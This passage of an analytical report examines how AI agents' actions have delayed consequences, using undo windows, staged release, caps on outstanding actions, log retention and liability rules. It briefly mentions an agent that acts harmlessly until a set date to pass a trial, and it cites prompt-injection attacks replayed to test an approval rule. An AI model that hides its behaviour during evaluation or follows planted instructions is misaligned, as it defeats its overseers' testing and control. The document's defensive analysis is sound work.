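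The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes found a person involved where there was none, although it was nearly always right when it found no one, according to a sample Anthropic checked by hand. People also seemed to be less involved in harder work. They appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

In the registry, 21.5% of tools are irreversible, compared with only 0.8% of calls. The two studies defined irreversibility differently, and one counted tools while the other counted calls. An agent that edits 200 files and then sends one email has taken one irreversible action in 201, or 0.5%. The study of calls sampled them individually, so agents that make many small edits have a large influence on its result, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

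Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and a task takes 100 calls, the average task includes 0.8 irreversible calls. If these were spread at random, 55% of tasks would include at least one.

The study provides little evidence about slow effects. Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls into one session, so it judged each call without seeing what followed. In the file store case, Claude would have seen a coding agent open a store of made-up test data, which looks harmless and easy to reverse. The study assistant's reply would not be in the data because it used no tool.

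### The undo window

Time plays a small part in these schemes. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for the undo window, and they say they did not test the expiry of saved copies. The only mention of time in the finance classes is the trade "within a cancel window". Zhai and colleagues' four classes have no time limits, although a ticket that a traveller can cancel today is worthless after the flight leaves.

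*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) grades harms instead of actions, but has the same gap. It rates eleven categories of harm by how reversible they are and how long they last, but leaves the delay before a harm appears, which it calls "manifestation latency", for future analysis. It ranks financial harm as the most reversible category, while the finance scheme classes a released payment as irreversible. Both can be right, since a bank may compensate a customer without getting the payment back.

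Google Cloud's "soft delete" feature keeps deleted files for a set period. In *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, the company tells customers to make this period long enough to notice an unwanted deletion and finish restoring the files. Restoring a billion files takes around four days at about 10 million an hour, so the company suggests more than seven days for very large collections. According to Google Cloud's *Soft Delete*, customers can choose a period between 7 and 90 days or switch the feature off.

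The same condition can apply to any action. None of the schemes above states it in this general form, which is a synthesis of Google's rule and the delays defined earlier. People can recover from an action in practice only if

$$D + R < U$$

where $D$ is the consequence delay, $R$ is the response delay and $U$ is the undo window, counted from the action. The response delay belongs in the sum because restoring files does little good while the agent is still deleting them. The window ends at the last moment when someone can start the repair and still finish it. If a company keeps deleted files for seven days and needs four to restore them, $U$ is three days.

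Suppose an agent deletes a small archive that staff open once every 30 days, and staff need one day to stop the agent and start restoring the files. If the storage keeps deleted files for seven days, staff will recover the archive only if they try to open it within six days of the deletion, a 20% chance. If the same command runs on storage that keeps deleted files for 90 days, they will always recover it.

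Whether an action can be undone in practice depends partly on the organisation. A company that checks its storage every morning can reverse deletions that would be permanent for a company that checks once a quarter.

### Ten actions compared

The times below are estimates for an imaginary company, bank or school. The times for the loan, the file store and the study assistant are based on the invented dates used earlier.

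| Action | Consequence delay plus response delay | Undo window | Recoverable in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An agent breaks a function in a draft program** | 1 hour: a test fails within a minute, and an engineer steps in | Years: the version history keeps every draft | Yes |
| **An agent books a hotel for the wrong week** | 1 day: the traveller reads the confirmation | 19 days: the stay is three weeks away, with free cancellation until two days before | Yes |
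| **An agent saves a false note that the backups work** | Up to 91 days: staff test the backups every quarter | Probably years: until a disk fails and someone needs the backup | Probably |
| **An agent deletes an archive** | Up to 31 days: staff open it monthly | 7 or 90 days, depending on the storage settings | Always with 90 days, seldom with 7 |
| **An agent rewrites a paragraph in a shared report** | 3 days: the next careful reader spots the error | 1 day: by then colleagues have usually edited the same lines | Not without losing later work |
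| **An agent pays an invoice into the wrong account** | 15 days: the supplier asks for the money after two weeks | 1 day: until the payment becomes final | No |
| **A lending agent approves a bad loan** | 335 days: an analyst has to trace a run of defaults | 1 day: until the lender pays out the money | No |
| **A coding agent leaves a file store open** | 171 days: an engineer finds the permission after a theft | 161 days: until an intruder copies the customer records | No, by ten days |
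| **A study assistant writes out full solutions** | 193 days: a teacher goes over the exam results | 99 days: until the exam, while the pupil can still learn the method | No |
| **An agent posts a private file on a public website** | 2 hours: a colleague sees the post | Minutes: until the first stranger downloads the file | No |

An action can be recoverable even after a long delay. The company will probably correct the false note about the backups in time, even if this takes three months, but two hours is too long for the public post. Ranking the two by delay alone would wrongly treat the note as more serious.

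Some of these answers could change if the action could be undone for longer or its effect were found sooner. The company can save the archive by keeping deleted files for longer. A weekly scan would find the open store long before day 161, and a quiz the next morning would leave three months to teach the pupil the method. Neither approach works for the loan, because the default comes long after the lender has paid out the money.

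These estimates are rough, but most of the comparisons aren't close. The lender doesn't need an exact figure to know that 335 days is longer than one day. Only the file store, where the two times differ by ten days, would need more precise figures, and there a weekly scan takes less work than a better estimate. Someone could still reasonably prefer a scheme that a computer can apply without guessing how long people will take to notice something.

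### Disclosure

A disclosure can be undone only until the first outsider reads the information. Deleting the original after that doesn't help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data someone has already copied, and recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a dialog shows users which steps a rollback would restore and which effects it can't reverse before they roll back an agent's work.

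Waghmare and Sufi classify intended disclosure as R4 and do not let a company lower that class. When disclosure is only a side effect, as when a program automatically notifies other people of a change, they grade the change itself. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance, since a reviewer who counts every notification as disclosure would choose a higher class.

A fixed R4 also hides whether the harm from a leak can still be prevented. If an agent posts a password, the company can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless. The undo window for the harm then lasts until someone uses the password, which may take several days. If the agent posts a patient's medical history, the company has no comparable remedy. Both disclosures are permanent and deserve approval beforehand, but noticing the leak within an hour instead of a week helps much only with the password.

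### Effects that others build on

Undoing an old action can destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent edited first and a colleague edited later. They compared three ways of removing the agent's edit, using four versions of the file that differed only in technical details such as line endings.

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
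|---|---|---|
| **Restore the whole earlier file** | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| **Restore only if nobody has edited since** | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| **Merge the versions** | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's | Left the file alone |

All four versions gave the same results. In a similar case involving a database, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased the row while making the database look as it had at the start. In Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, the documented undo steps back by one change. When a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's change from the latest version and left the agent's in place.

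Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives. They chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often such losses happen. The edits also came one at a time, and the recovery methods were part of the experiment, not of their classification software.

When later work depends on an action, the undo window closes gradually as the cost of reversing the action rises. Suppose colleagues make five changes a day that depend on a faulty piece of code, and each would cost \$50 to redo. If the company is willing to spend \$2,000 on undoing the fault, its window is eight days, even if the version history goes back for years.

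Zhai and colleagues count this kind of waste when they measure the loss from revising a task, which combines the compensation required with the work the agent throws away. They prove that, if both grow the further back the agent goes, the loss is smallest when it returns to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. In simulated tasks such as arranging a trip, this method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. The results were of similar quality, scoring 3.07 out of 5 with this method and 3.17 with starting again. But the user's correction always arrived while the agent was still working, and the discarded work was the agent's own. An agent corrected in August would also have to allow for whatever colleagues had built since March.

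### Actions that are harmless one at a time

Hsu and colleagues note that agents can do together what none of them has permission to do alone. For example, one retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. They therefore recommend recording a class for the whole system and testing the agents together.

Waghmare and Sufi's software handles one such combination. Once an agent has read data, the software raises to R4 any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recordings of earlier experiments in which attackers had planted instructions for an agent. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that had served the attacker. Their software would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a rule that asks before every change would have asked before 18. On 1,209 ordinary runs, the software would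 have asked 1,904 times and the rule 1,895 times.

All 11 extra cases depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. If it counts as ordinary reading, the figure falls back to 18. The recordings also came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows how the attacks would have continued after a refusal.

This check works within a single session, but some combinations of actions take months to form. Suppose a lending agent approves many sound loans to builders. If builders eventually make up 40% of the lender's borrowers, a slump in construction could ruin the lender, even though no single approval deserved a stricter class. The lender could instead classify approvals by a running total, so that an otherwise ordinary approval needs a person's consent if it would raise the builders' share above 20%.

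Some combinations are easier to undo than their parts suggest. When harm requires several conditions at once, people can prevent it as long as they can still reverse one of them, but they first have to notice that the conditions could cause harm together. Removing the customer records or closing the permission would have prevented the theft at any time before the intruder reached the file store.

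### When nobody knows the delay

Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call it doesn't recognise as R4. A company could be equally cautious about time by assuming that any unknown delay is longer than the undo window. But that would put most new kinds of action in the strictest class, because nobody has yet seen how their mistakes are discovered.

The average delay for past errors can be misleading too. If half of an agent's errors surface after two days and half after 60, a seven-day window is long enough for half of them, even though the average delay is 31 days. The relevant figure is the share of errors that people find and respond to before the window closes. This share is likely to look too high at first because the slowest errors are not yet in the records.

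When an effect already exists, a company can set the delay instead of estimating it. If it checks every file within five days of the agent deleting it and can respond within one more day, it will meet a seven-day window whenever the check recognises a wrong deletion.

### Who should assign the class

A tool's maker knows whether it has an undo command, and MCP lets makers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy something. Under the MCP specification, however, users should not rely on hints from an untrusted source. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes, the classes differed from those in their registry for 118 of 481 tools. The hints also cannot express compensation.

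The toolmaker also can't know how the customer will use the tool. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. Classifying "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

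Hsu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for banks. They attach the description to a particular deployment, with its own model, tools and credentials, and say a vendor's certificate is not enough. The deploying company is also the only party that knows how often its staff look at the agent's work and how long it keeps backups, so it should assign the class, using the toolmaker's information about what an undo command restores and how long the command remains available.

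That leaves a conflict of interest, because a milder class means fewer interruptions for the team that runs the agent. Someone outside the team should at least approve any lowering of a class. Waghmare and Sufi require a written reason for lowering one. Hsu and colleagues distinguish claims that an institution only asserts from those it has tested and those an independent assessor has tested, and they suggest more assurance for riskier agents. They also withdraw a description when the model, tools or permissions change significantly. Recorded delays should be withdrawn after such changes too, because a new model may make mistakes that take longer to notice.

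People outside the company, such as a customer whose record an agent has changed, may spot an error months before any audit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that such a customer should be able to challenge the action without access to the company's internal software. An easy way to complain would shorten the consequence delay on which the action's class depends, and the customer wouldn't need to assign the class.

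A company can test some of its estimates directly, for example by deleting a dummy archive without warning the staff and timing how long they take to notice and start restoring it. If they take 12 days and the storage keeps deleted files for 7, the company should treat such deletions as irreversible, even though the tool has an undo command.

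## Waiting periods, staged release, records and liability

A company that takes 12 days to notice a wrong deletion, but keeps deleted files for only seven, can make its agent wait before deleting anything. It can also release the agent gradually, limit the number of actions whose results are still unknown, or keep records long enough to trace a late outcome. Courts and contracts can make someone pay for a bad outcome. Most of these arrangements limit the damage that can build up during the delay, but few shorten the delay.

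### Waiting before an irreversible action

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. They were thinking of decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Someone who waits can use what they learn in the meantime to decide, which is no longer possible after building.

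Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete an old archive. Storage costs \$1,000 a month, so deleting the archive today saves \$12,000 over the next year. There is a 10% chance that the company will need it that year, and rebuilding it would cost \$50,000. Deleting it today is therefore worth

$$12{,}000 - 0.1 \times 50{,}000 = 7{,}000$$

dollars, which is better than keeping it. But suppose staff will know in a month whether they need the archive. If they do, the company keeps it and saves nothing. If they don't, it deletes the archive and saves eleven months of storage. Waiting is then worth

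$$0.9 \times 11{,}000 = 9{,}900$$

dollars, or \$2,900 more than deleting today.

The gain depends on what the company learns during that month. If a real need has probability $q$ of showing up in time, waiting is worth $6{,}000 + 3{,}900q$ dollars, which is more than immediate deletion only if $q$ is above about 26%. A company should therefore choose a waiting period that includes some event likely to reveal the need, such as the end-of-quarter accounts.

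Waiting doesn't help when the information comes from the action itself. If a lender holds every loan for 120 days before paying it out, it learns nothing about repayment, because borrowers can't default on money they haven't received. The hold only delays any defaults by 120 days. A two-day hold might still be useful, because it could give an employer time to confirm that a payslip is genuine.

A hold lengthens the undo window by letting people cancel an action before it takes effect. If an invoice has the wrong account number and the error only comes to light when the supplier complains two weeks later, a one-day hold is too short. Holding every payment for 15 days would make all the suppliers complain. A one-day hold would be enough if someone phoned the supplier during it to confirm the account number.

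The hold also has to come before the irreversible step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, and only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent. Some systems may have had checkpoints that their developers didn't describe.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company lets a new agent handle a small share of the work before giving it the rest. If the trial lasts $m$ days, the agent takes $r'$ actions a day, and each outcome takes $D$ days to appear, then

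$$\text{outcomes observed} = r' \times (m - D)$$

or none at all if $m$ is shorter than $D$. A lender that gives a new agent 25 of its 500 daily loans learns the final outcome of none of them in a 90-day trial. After 150 days, it has made 3,750 trial loans and knows how 750 of them turned out.

The trial takes even longer if the fault is small. The table uses the same calculation as for the lender's rewritten instructions, assuming a normal default rate of 4% and a comparison group of equally many loans under the old agent.

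| Default rate with the new agent | Trial loans needed | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 550 | 142 days |
| 5% | 6,700 | 13 months |
| 4.2% | 154,000 | 17 years |

The bottom row shows the fault from the earlier loss calculations, in which the agent wrongly grants 0.2% of loans. No realistic trial would detect it from defaults alone. If developers kept releasing a new model every 60 days, two would come out before even the shortest trial in the table ended.

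The trial limits losses even before it produces results. If the new agent doubles the default rate, each loan it makes costs the lender an extra \$80 on average. Over 142 days, the extra losses total \$284,000 for the trial loans, compared with \$5.7 million if the agent had handled every loan from the start.

Early results can also be misleading. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019), a theoretical paper on pay, gives an illustrative example in which an employee chooses between a short-term approach and a better, long-term one. The short-term approach succeeds 50% of the time in every period, while the long-term approach succeeds 33% of the time in the first period, 56% in the second and 70% in the third. A trial that ended after one period would favour the short-term approach. The paper's model also implies that a company learns nothing while good and bad choices fail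 at the same rate. The lender is in this position for the first 29 days of every loan, when no payment is due.

An agent could also pass a trial by acting harmlessly until a predetermined date, by which time its developers would have released it widely. Osogami (2025) warns of this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* as a possibility, not as something developers have observed. A longer trial would help only if it ran past that date.

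### Caps on outstanding actions

A company can also decide how much it is willing to lose and work backwards. If that amount is $L$, the formula for the harm before correction gives a maximum rate of

$$r \le \frac{L}{p \times h \times (D + R)}$$

where $p$ is the largest share of flawed actions the company wants to guard against, $h$ is the loss from each, and $D + R$ is the delay until correction. Suppose the lender can afford to lose \$1 million, loses \$2,000 on each bad loan, and wants to guard against a fault that makes the agent wrongly grant 5% of its loans. It can then have at most 10,000 loans outstanding. If outcomes take 120 days and the lender corrects the agent at once, this allows 83 loans a day instead of 500.

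Capping the number of outstanding loans is better than setting a daily limit because the cap adjusts to the delay. If the analysts who trace defaults fall behind, loans stay in the count longer, so the agent has to slow down. Under a fixed daily limit, the agent would continue at the same speed while the lender's exposure grew.

The slowdown costs about \$2.4 million a year if the lender makes 417 fewer loans a day, a repaid loan earns \$100 and 4% of borrowers default, which makes the average loan worth \$16. The cap reduces the cost of the fault before correction from \$6 million to \$1 million, so on average it pays for itself only if such a fault occurs at least once every two years or so. A lender that would go bankrupt after losing \$6 million might reasonably pay for the cap even if the fault were much rarer. It could also have staff handle the remaining applications, if that costs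 less than \$16 each.

Early evidence can loosen the cap. If the lender counts a loan as half a loan once the borrower has made the payment due on day 30, the agent can approve about 133 loans a day. But that payment is only a surrogate for the loan's outcome, and an agent could lower the count by giving every borrower a payment-free month.

Some actions have no date on which anyone can call them harmless. A temporary permission should stay in the count until someone closes it. If the cap is 20 open permissions, a coding agent that reaches it has to close one before opening another, which removes an existing hazard as well as limiting the total. A change to a program is harder to handle because the company may stop counting it after 90 days, while an error in it could take a year to surface and do damage. A cap on the number of actions also doesn't help if a single action can cause a ruinous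 loss.

### Limiting consecutive steps instead

Osogami proposes a different limit, on how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, to prevent extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. He argues that an agent's actions are easy to observe and count, whereas regulators can't list the dangerous states of the world in advance. They also can't rely on the amount of computation used in training, he says, because agents gain much of their ability from computation they use while running.

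In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take $T$ consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. Developers would give regulators a list of the agent's possible actions, the maximum number of steps before a person must intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could leave out steps that have little outside effect, such as internal reasoning.

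The limit would barely affect the lending agent. It might read a file, check a credit record and approve the loan. If each application counted as a separate sequence, the agent could stay within a three-step limit while accumulating 60,000 outstanding loans. A coding agent that needed 200 steps to speed up a program would exceed the limit, even though anyone could check the result that evening.

Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk, and his proposal targets plans in which many acceptable actions combine into something dangerous. A cap on outstanding actions wouldn't necessarily stop such a plan. But he assumes that people can easily identify and exclude individually harmful actions during development. That is doubtful for actions with slow effects, because approving a loan or granting a permission looks acceptable at the time.

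Delay also affects how quickly regulators could raise the limit. Osogami suggests that an agent might count as very low-risk if it shows no unacceptable behaviour "for a certain period of time". If each extra step required 120 days of observation, going from 10 steps to 100 would take almost 30 years. Regulators would presumably raise the limit by more than one step at a time, although Osogami does intend his rule to slow the growth of autonomy. A shorter observation period would let regulators raise the limit faster, but would miss any harm that took longer to appear.

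The two limits could be combined. Under Osogami's proposal, developers and deployers define how to measure the length of a sequence, and a regulator reviews what they submit. Developers and deployers could propose counting an agent's outstanding actions across all its sessions and requiring human involvement when the total gets too high.

### Records that outlast the delay

People can use an outcome to correct an agent or support a claim for damages only if they can connect it to the agent's action. The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to keep the automatic logs of "high-risk" systems for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's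 or deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set different periods.

If outcomes took twelve months to appear, a company that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would delete every log six months before the outcome appeared. If delays instead averaged twelve months and followed an exponential distribution, as the lifetimes of software flaws roughly do, about 61% of errors would surface after the company had deleted their logs.

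The three invented cases all began on 3 March, so a log kept for six months would last until 3 September. The engineer who found the open file store on 20 August would have had two weeks left to check the log. The teacher who learned on 5 September how the pupil had revised would have been two days too late, and the analyst who traced the defaults in January more than four months too late.

The law might still require a lender to keep its logs for longer. A regulator could argue that the "appropriate" period for a system that assesses one-year loans is more than a year. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must also keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may set a longer period.

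None of these log duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent could lose its exemption if replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

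Many agents will fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk, even if it controls access to thousands of customer records.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, to order the companies it supervises to retain data. It gives the office five years from an infringement to impose a fine, so a company could lawfully delete a log four and a half years before that deadline. A retention order helps only if the office suspects something before the company deletes the log.

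Keeping full transcripts for ten years would create a privacy risk, since they may contain private information. A lender could delete each transcript after a year but keep a short record of the loan number, the model version, the instructions in force and the reason for approval until every loan has ended. The short record would be enough to trace most defaults, though perhaps not to explain them.

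A record is also of little use to someone who can't act on it. Of the 63 papers and documents in the audit, 37 clearly described how the system monitored or recorded the agent's activity, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it.

### Liability for late damage

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even if they weren't careless. It explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

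The time limits allow for some delay. An injured person has three years to start a claim, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. This period starts at roughly the moment of detection, so a long consequence delay doesn't use it up. But the claim must also start within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to emerge.

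The ten-year period starts when the product goes on sale, so a user harmed by a later action has less time to start a claim. If a health assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and damages a user's home medical equipment in January 2035, the user has two years left. If its advice causes a slow-developing illness, the user may have until January 2052. A substantial modification restarts the period, but an update that the manufacturer foresaw in its original risk assessment may not count as one.

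For most agents, the kinds of damage covered matter more than the ten-year limit. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. So the lender can't claim for its losses on bad loans, the software company can't claim for the theft, and the pupil can't claim for a poor exam result. Customers whose records were stolen would usually have to rely on data protection law, because copying data doesn't destroy it.

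A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence is especially useful against claims for slow effects, because the first victims may suffer harm that no one has seen before. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

Weak record-keeping could undermine the rules on evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. But the duty covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a manufacturer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months could argue that it had nothing to disclose. The victim could still ask the court to presume a defect on the grounds that proving one was excessively difficult, but would have to show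 that a defect was likely.

### Paying only after the outcome

A damages award may arrive long after a young company has gone out of business. A customer can avoid this problem by holding back part of the payment until the outcome is known. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp work out how long to wait before paying. In their model, an employee makes a hidden choice whose consequences appear gradually. The employer wants to reward the right choice but can't take back more than it has promised to pay.

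Applied to a human loan officer, the choice is whether to check applications carefully. Suppose this costs the officer \$1,000 worth of effort, and the lender pays a bonus only if no bad loan has come to light by time $t$. A clean record is better evidence of care the longer it lasts. The model measures this with

$$I(t) = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{careless}}(t)}{S_{\text{careful}}(t)}$$

where $S$ is the probability of a clean record up to time $t$. At first $I$ is zero, because everyone has a clean record. To make care worthwhile, the bonus must be worth at least $1{,}000/I(t)$ dollars to the officer in advance. But the officer is more impatient than the lender, so the cost to the lender is

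$$\frac{1{,}000}{I(t)} \times e^{\Delta r\, t}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their annual discount rates. The table assumes that bad loans come to light at a rate of one a year for a careful officer and two a year for a careless one, and that $\Delta r$ is 10%.

| Bonus paid after | $I(t)$ | Value to the officer | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.22 | \$4,521 | \$4,635 |
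| 1 year | 0.63 | \$1,582 | \$1,748 |
| 2.4 years | 0.91 | \$1,100 | \$1,398 |
| 5 years | 0.99 | \$1,007 | \$1,660 |

An early bonus has to be large because a careless officer would often receive it too. After 2.4 years, the evidence improves too slowly to justify a longer wait. The calculation assumes that the officer would take the job for this bonus. If the lender has to pay more than that to attract anyone, it may do best to split the money between an early payment and a later one. In the model, the lender never needs more than two payment dates unless the officer dislikes risk, in which case it should spread the payments more widely.

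An AI agent has no salary to withhold, so the model applies to the people who decide how carefully to build, test and supervise the agent. The lender could put part of the developer's fee into an account held by a third party, and release it when the loans end. The money would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2014) study bank employees who both win business and check it. The results of winning business are visible immediately, but the results of checking it emerge only gradually. A developer faces a similar choice between releasing an agent quickly and testing it for longer.

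Some of the model's assumptions fit developers badly. The officer makes one choice, while a developer may replace its AI model every two months, so the contract needs records that link each loan to a model version. The lender also influences the results through its instructions and supervision, and might blame the developer for the lender's own mistakes to keep the money. A withheld fee of \$100,000 also gives a developer little reason to prevent a loss of \$100 million.

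The contract also gives the developer a reason to hide failures, because an undetected bad loan doesn't appear on its record. If the lender discovered only half of the bad loans, the best date for the bonus would move from 2.4 years to 3.6, and the cost for each \$1,000 of effort would rise from \$1,398 to about \$1,717. The lender could save up to \$319 of that by finding the other half. It should check the loans itself or hire someone independent to do it, and keep its own copy of the logs.
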